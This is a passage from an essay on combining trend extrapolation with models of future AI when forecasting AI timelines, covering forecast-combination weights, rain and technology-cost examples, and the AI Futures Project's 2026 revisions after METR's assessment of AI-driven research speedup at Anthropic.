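The physical model's weight has the same form. A third component, random noise, gets the weight that makes the squares of all three weights add up to one. Two invented cases show how the weights shift.

| | ρ for radar | ρ for model | Radar weight | Model weight | Noise weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
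| Later | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The physical model gains weight here even though it is no more accurate than before. Noise gains even more weight because neither source is very accurate by this point, and running the system many times with different noise gives a wide range of forecasts. The noise serves a similar purpose to the broad distribution N, which a timeline can include in case neither source is right. Radar loses weight first in the layers for small features, because those features last only tens of minutes.

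Imhoff and colleagues tested the system on three periods of heavy rain in Belgium and the Netherlands in 2021, including the July floods. They made 1,544 forecasts, each reaching 12 hours ahead. The physical model began to outperform radar extrapolation after 2.5 to six hours for rain of at least one millimetre an hour, and after two to 2.5 hours for rain of at least five millimetres an hour. But on a measure that compares the whole range of forecasts with the outcome, extrapolation scored better for all 12 hours in two of the three periods. It often predicted no rain, which was right for much of the map, and the measure favours a set of forecasts over a single forecast, which was all the physical model provided.

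The blend generally did as well as its best component or better. A much simpler rule, which moved all the weight from radar to the physical model between the first and third hours, sometimes did just as well. For the June storms, this rule did better in two of the four river catchments because STEPS tended to rely on radar for too long. In January, when the rain was steadier, the simple rule often switched too early.

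### Fifty-three technologies

Forecasts of technology costs are a closer comparison than rain forecasts, because they reach years ahead, as AI forecasts do. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went back through the price histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and forecast each one's cost from its own recent trend. They used the logarithm of cost because costs tend to change by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount.

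In their basic model, the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that average τ years into the future. The error is

error = τ · (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

An average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The future shocks add K² each. So the variance of the error is

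K²τ²/m + K²τ = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term in τ comes from chance events after the forecast is made, and would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The term in τ² comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, and becomes the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon τ much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, mainly because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Adjusting the formula for this made it fit the data. Fitting the trend to more years reduced the errors, so old data were still useful.

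The test slightly favored extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not clearly improving over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. But the forecast errors include those from trends that broke, and the method still gave usable forecasts.

### The weight that minimises error

Suppose the extrapolation has error variance V_E and a model of the future system has V_M. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, a weighted average of the two has variance

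w²V_E + (1 − w)²V_M

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2wV_E = 2(1 − w)V_M, so

w = V_M ÷ (V_E + V_M)

Each forecast therefore gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. The economists Bates and Granger published this approach in 1969, as *Forecast combinations* recounts.

In this invented example, K is 0.3, the trend is fitted to six years of data, and the model's variance is always 1.

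| Years ahead | Variance of extrapolation | Best weight on extrapolation | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The two sources should get equal weight when the forecast looks 5.7 years ahead. At ten years, extrapolation's variance is more than twice the model's, but it should still get a weight of 0.29 because a second independent estimate is useful even if it is less precise.

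These weights are for averaging two estimates of a quantity, such as the logarithm of AI's time horizon in 2032. They aren't the probabilities of two rival accounts of the future, although a similar argument applies to those. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, the chance that it is still intact is 90% after one year, 73% after three, 53% after six and 35% after ten.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

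In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances from past errors. Weights based on these estimates often do no better than equal weights, a result economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. In M4, a 2018 contest among forecasting methods, an equally weighted average came third on the yearly data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best weighting schemes in Stock and Watson's 2004 comparison often made little or no use of past performance.

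Noise in the estimates explains much of this. In the example, the best weight on extrapolation six years ahead is 0.48. If a forecaster estimates that weight from five past errors from each source, the estimate has a one-in-ten chance of falling outside the range 0.15 to 0.82, even if the errors follow a bell curve. At either end of that range the variance is about 0.75, compared with 0.52 for equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) likewise finds that an estimated weight can be further from the best one than an equal weight is, and adds that changes in the underlying process make such estimates less reliable.

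Another reason is that moderate changes in the weights often make little difference. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the forecasts being combined can easily be much larger than the effect of changing the weights. So even when one set of weights is better, it may take many forecasts to show it.

More sophisticated weights can also make a forecast worse. Imhoff and colleagues tried a version of STEPS that allows for correlated errors, which should in theory be better. In the one case they tested, it gave the physical model negative weights in some layers, and the blended forecast was much worse for the first three hours.

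Equal weights are a poor choice when one source is far better than the other. For a one-year forecast in the example, they give nearly three times the variance of the best weights. Weights estimated from five past errors from each source would usually do better than equal weights.

AI forecasters have far fewer errors to learn from at long range. There has been time for only one complete ten-year forecast since deep learning took off in 2012, and the milestones that matter most haven't happened. Any weight estimated from that record would be mostly noise. For distant dates, forecasters should therefore start from equal weights and depart from them only with strong reason to think one source is much better. They should also avoid double counting, since equal weights would favour whichever method had the most versions.

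### How noisy is AI progress?

To apply the formula to AI, a forecaster needs a value for K. In Farmer and Lafond's data it ranges from about 0.02 for milk to 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the fitted line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly improvement in logarithms)

METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, which is an improvement of about 1.22 a year on this scale. That is faster than any of the 53 technologies, so estimating K for it means extending the line beyond the data, which would give a K of about 0.95.

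A recent result also suggests that 0.3 is too low. Ten months after o3's release, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, while the old trend implied about five. That difference would be three standard deviations if K were 0.3, but slightly less than one if K were 0.95. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, so this is weak evidence, but trends in AI abilities are probably much noisier than in the example.

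### How good are models of future AI?

The larger problem is V_M, because a model's error could be enormous even if it doesn't grow as the forecast extends further ahead. A physical weather model deserves more weight beyond six hours ahead because meteorologists know the equations and have checked its forecasts against the weather many times. Nobody knows the equivalent equations for AI, and models of future AI have no comparable record.

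The people who build such models may also be too confident in them. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In the example, a bias of that size would raise the model's mean squared error from 1 to 2.2 and the best weight on extrapolation at ten years from 0.29 to 0.48.

The next table varies both assumptions, with six years of data throughout. A variance of 5.3 corresponds to a typical error of one order of magnitude. That is modest for a model of future AI, since the medians of Cotra's six hypotheses about the computation required span 13 orders of magnitude.

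| K | Model's variance | Weight on extrapolation at 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years | Equal weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 5.7 years |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 13.6 years |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.0 year |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 3.7 years |

The weight on extrapolation falls with distance in every row, but the distance at which the two weights are equal ranges from one year to nearly 14. The last row seems the most realistic for a measure like the time horizon, because both sources in that row are very uncertain. Even in that row, the numbers are too rough to justify choosing a weight of 0.33 over 0.5 at six years.

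### When the weight shouldn't fall

All these calculations assume that the two sources make independent errors, but the errors of technology forecasts are often correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which predicts costs from the passage of time, with Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

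If C is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight on extrapolation becomes

w = (V_M − C) ÷ (V_E + V_M − 2C)

Suppose a model of a future system uses the same growth forecast as the trend and adds an independent error with variance V. Its forecast is then the extrapolation plus noise, so V_M is V_E + V and C is V_E. The formula gives extrapolation a weight of V ÷ V, which is 1, so extrapolation should get all the weight however far ahead the forecast extends.

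Models of future AI usually include something that current trends don't, such as an estimate of how much computation a task requires. But looking further ahead is not in itself a reason to shift weight from current systems to a model that takes its growth rates from current trends. The case is much stronger if the model predicts how growth will change, for example because spending reaches a limit or AI speeds up research.

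The weight also depends on the kind of task. STEPS uses different weights for large and small features of the same storm, and someone forecasting AI progress can likewise use different weights for coding and housework. If Erdil is right about tasks that AI can't yet do, extrapolation deserves little weight for those tasks, even in a forecast for next year.

AI systems change more in a year when progress is faster. In three years, the time horizon would double about five times at seven months per doubling, but nine times at four months per doubling. Nine doublings at the slower rate would take more than five years. Forecasters should therefore expect a trend to become unreliable in fewer years when progress speeds up.

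### Using a falling weight in a timeline

A forecaster averaging two timelines can't just lower the weight for each later date. In the earlier worked example, extrapolation gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2029, 80% by 2032 and 90% by 2036, while the model gave 15%, 30% and 40%. The weights on extrapolation for those dates, which are three, six and ten years after 2026, are 0.71, 0.48 and 0.29, so the averages are 40%, 54% and 55%. Between 2032 and 2036, both sources rise by ten percentage points, but the average rises by less than one. If the weight fell slightly faster, the chance of having reached the milestone by 2036 would be lower than the chance by 2032, which is impossible.

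The solution is to apply the weight to the chance that AI reaches the milestone in each period if it hasn't done so before then. For 2029 to 2032, extrapolation gives a 60% chance, because 30 of its remaining 50 percentage points fall in those years. The model gives about 18%, because 15 of its remaining 85 points do. With a weight of 0.48 on extrapolation, the average is 38%.

Doing this for each period gives a 40% chance by 2029, 63% by 2032 and 72% by 2036. A fixed weight of two thirds on extrapolation gives 38%, 63% and 73%, which is almost the same. Lowering the weight over time changes little here because much of the probability falls in the first few years, when extrapolation still has most of the weight. It would matter more for a milestone that both sources place in the 2040s.

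## How did forecasters combine the evidence in 2026?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publicly revised its timelines three times in 2026. It publishes its model, lets readers change the inputs and explains why each forecaster's dates moved. These publications show in unusual detail how forecasters combined measured trends with ideas about a future system, and how they responded when a measurement surprised them.

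### From a time horizon to a date

The project released the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. The model's first milestone is an *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's Bio Anchors, the model estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires and when developers will have it. Cotra based the compute requirement largely on the brain, while the AI Futures Model originally based it on METR's time horizons.

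The forecaster first estimates how the time horizon rises with effective compute, then chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Together these give the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. The model then simulates how effective compute grows, allowing for limits on chips, money and staff, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Running the simulation many times with different inputs produces a timeline.

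The slope of the trend is the most reliable of these inputs. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth.

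The required horizon is a much bigger problem because the forecaster has to guess how an AI that could replace a company's engineers would score on METR's tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The shape of the curve also depends partly on a judgement about the future system. In the model, the horizon can grow faster than exponentially, and so reach infinity at a finite date, even without help from AI. If a milestone is 10.7 doublings away and the next doubling takes four months, the wait is 43 months at a constant rate. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

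In 2025, the blogger titotal criticized this assumption in the project's earlier model, arguing that the faster-than-exponential curve had no empirical support and that the particular curve was arbitrary. Lifland agreed that the choice was fairly arbitrary, and the project paid titotal $500 for finding some mistakes. But Lifland defended the general idea of faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, since an AI that can do a century of work probably has most of the skills it needs for a millennium.

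That argument is plausible at horizons of centuries, but it doesn't show that doublings are already getting easier at horizons of hours or weeks, where this assumption affects the forecast most. Lifland had originally given faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance. Someone who gave it almost no chance would have put a lower probability on full coding automation by the end of 2027, though still above 10% by his calculation.

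### April: a shorter doubling time and a lower bar

By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead thought coding had progressed faster than they had expected. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR had revised its set of tasks, and new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024.

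Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year at an 80% success rate. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at 70 minutes.

A simple extrapolation from those 70 minutes, with 2,000 working hours in a year, shows how much each change matters.

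| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | October 2031 | March 2030 |
| 1 year | January 2031 | September 2029 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by six to nine months. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than those in the table because progress can accelerate in his model.

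Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This is somewhat reasonable, because if an AI with a 70-minute horizon already does much of an engineer's work, an AI may not need a three-year horizon to do all of it. But Opus 4.6 also contributed to the shorter doubling time, so he brought his date forward twice because of the same model. Both changes would be justified only if its usefulness to engineers was evidence of something that its score on METR's tasks didn't capture.

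The faster trend may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's new estimates, says that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a large share of computing spending and developers can no longer raise that share quickly.

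### August: adding uplift and revenue

In August the forecasters added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies software engineers' output, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue.

For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted a curve relating annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computation a company sells instead of using for research. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, and their median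 estimates of current growth were between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

Industry revenue can also grow at an increasing rate when each company's growth rate is constant. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold each year, their total grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

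Each author set personal weights on the three methods, and the model averaged the resulting timelines as a mixture. Uplift got the most weight because the authors thought they knew better what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what horizon or revenue it would have. They also expected uplift's growth to be closer to exponential than the time horizon's, so the forecast would depend less on the disputed curve. But METR can measure the time horizon, while estimates of uplift rely heavily on what engineers say about their own work. In effect, the authors accepted a less reliable measurement of current systems so that they could use a threshold they could defend.

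### The uplift forecast

The simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. If u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then

wait = D · log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one is the part of the speed that comes from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

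| Present uplift | Required uplift | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months |

The requirement is 32 in the full AI Futures Model's median case, which adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters much more. The table's lowest values, 1.04 and 1.2, come from a METR experiment, and the highest, 4, comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

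An earlier study found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR's larger follow-up, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, probably underestimates how much AI speeds up developers. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study lost people who probably benefited from AI most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

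The Anthropic survey probably gives too high a figure. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely.

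A biased survey might still show the right growth rate. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The forecasters argue that overestimates don't affect this rate unless the bias is growing. This holds if staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, but a growing bias is quite possible when a company's best-known product is improving quickly. If the true uplift had risen from 1.25 to only 2, uplift minus one would have doubled twice in those seven months instead of 3.6 times. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both thought growth was slower.

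### Three methods, one date

These were the authors' August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

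Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, so how he weighted them barely affected his timeline. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. A comparison with *AI 2027* also pointed to mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, so he moved his median one month earlier.

The methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. One person chose all the inputs. The authors tried not to look at results first, but they say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland, however, looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The measurements also overlap, because a better coding model raises the time horizon, the uplift and the revenue.

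All three methods also use the same simulation to turn required effective compute into a date, so an error in the simulation affects all of them. Suppose each method has a typical error of one year. Averaging the three would reduce that to about seven months if their errors were independent, but only to about 11 months if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8.

Lifland and Halstead made larger adjustments than Kokotajlo, and in the opposite direction. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed. He had done the same with the project's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thought was the better date. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model had been tested more thoroughly. He also worried that a shortage of training data could slow progress more than it did in the model.

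Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to assuming a 20% chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035. In the notation from the discussion of mixtures, u is the 20% chance that the model is wrong, and N is the broad distribution used in that case.

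### METR goes inside Anthropic

These adjustments treated unknown errors mainly as a reason to expect later dates, but the next surprise pointed to earlier ones. On November 5 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, had staff at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use.

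The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says growth in scores rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025. METR's central estimate was that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

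METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster therefore has to decide both how far to trust METR's judgement and how to read the public graph.

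Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate has an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which is added to the original rate of 1. The same calculation using METR's estimate for all developers gives 1.3.

In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold would take much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computation for experiments.

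*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. In an unpublished version of that document, the company's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anyone who had given the public statement much weight would have been less surprised in November, but METR's criticism of the staff survey had been a good reason to discount it.

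### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Soon after METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Progress at the frontier had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the frontier should be moving at about four times its original rate, but each company seems to have had only one doubling.

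METR partly allows for this by saying other causes probably mattered more at first. But if the overall pace stayed at 1.9 times the old rate while AI's share of the speedup grew to 80%, the other causes must have faded as AI's help increased. That could have happened, but it would be a coincidence. Or the pace may have risen during the year, and the scores are too noisy to show it.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate, fitted the public data quite well. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it.

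Both critics show that the public data can't establish a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. They don't show that AI's contribution was small, and they haven't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The 1.3 from the data for all developers would be at the top of that range.

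### New dates by several methods

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs good *research taste* as well as coding ability. Research taste is skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run, and at learning from the results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
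| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

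The straight-line forecast for research taste gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The forecast based on uplift per ECI point gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and December if the staff's reports are accurate.

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date because it lets each gain in automation speed up the next. The simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure also tended to have better research taste already. In the median one, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May moved the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7.

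One can check some of the assumptions in the matching simulations. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. These results support the simulations that assume good research taste, though real research often lacks verifiable answers.

The methods in the table share even more evidence than the three from August. Several rely on METR's estimate of the acceleration, and others on Anthropic's reports about its own work. If Anthropic's data are misleading, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

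The new forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was a large change for its authors. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He worries that some people are overreacting, and argues that many are only now making changes that earlier evidence had justified. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who less than a year earlier had expected AGI in "the next decade or two", now expects superintelligence by 2030.

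In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Extra research labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computation, which counts against the view that a shortage of computation for experiments blocks any speedup. But such a shortage could still appear later. Some new algorithms might also work only in larger training runs, so more research alone wouldn't find them.

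### Two ways to learn from a surprise

A forecaster who has averaged two models can use Bayes' rule to reweight them after a surprise, as in the olympiad bet. Suppose the forecaster had favoured the AI Futures Model by 2:1 over a hypothetical rival that gave a 20% chance of a speedup this large. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave at most 4%.

new odds = 2 × (0.04 ÷ 0.20) = 0.4

After a single bad miss, the model's odds fall from 2:1 to 0.4:1 and its weight falls from 67% to 29%, so the rival gets most of the weight in the forecast.

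This procedure needs a rival model that gave its probability in advance, because anyone can design a model afterwards that fits a 1.7-fold speedup, and such a model deserves little credit. The procedure also assumes that the two models cover the reasonable possibilities. If both had given the result a 1% probability, the odds between them wouldn't change, but the forecaster should suspect that both were wrong.

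Under Bayes' rule, evidence from current systems can favour a model of future systems over extrapolation. METR's measurement of a 1.7-fold speedup counts most heavily against a forecast that extends the old pace without acceleration, because that forecast gave such a speedup almost no chance. The measurement favours models in which AI speeds up its own development, even those that predicted a smaller speedup. Someone who had combined a constant trend with such a model should therefore shift weight towards the model of the future system.

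For the last method in their table, Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's figures, and forecast from the rest. This also follows Bayes' rule, but applies it to the possible inputs of one model instead of to the choice between models. It assumes that the model's structure is right and that its range of inputs includes the true values. If the acceleration has a cause that isn't in the model, such as Anthropic catching up with OpenAI's training methods, the remaining simulations match the observed speed for the wrong reason, and the dates they give for later milestones may be badly off.

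The forecasters also compared this procedure's results with the simpler extrapolations and looked for mistakes in the model, but they reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

A forecaster can both filter a model's simulations and change the weight given to that model. Suppose 80% of the model's matching simulations produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, compared with 40% of the rival model's. Averaging the two with the old 2:1 weights gives a 67% chance, while the new weights give 51%. In this example, filtering the simulations without changing the weights would make the forecast much too confident.

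Both calculations so far treat the 1.7-fold speedup as a fact, when it is an estimate that depends partly on a guess. The evidence is really that METR reported it. Suppose METR would produce such a report 60% of the time if the true speedup were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A model that gave the large speedup a 4% chance then gave the report a 12% chance:

0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.12

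The rival gave both the speedup and the report a 20% chance. The odds favoring the model over the rival therefore fall only from 2:1 to 1.2:1, and the model keeps 55% of the weight instead of 29%.

Allowing for error matters even more when filtering simulations. On these numbers, the chance that the true speedup is at least 1.7 is only 20% under the model, even after METR's report, because futures with a speedup that large account for 0.024 of the 0.12. Keeping only those futures would discard the other 80% of the probability. A forecaster can instead keep every simulation and weight it by how likely METR's report would have been if that simulation were true. Slower futures then stay in the forecast, with less weight than before.

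Future measurements may be no more precise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's next study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI's research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. As measurement becomes harder, forecasters should adjust their weights less in response to each new result, even if the abilities are changing faster.
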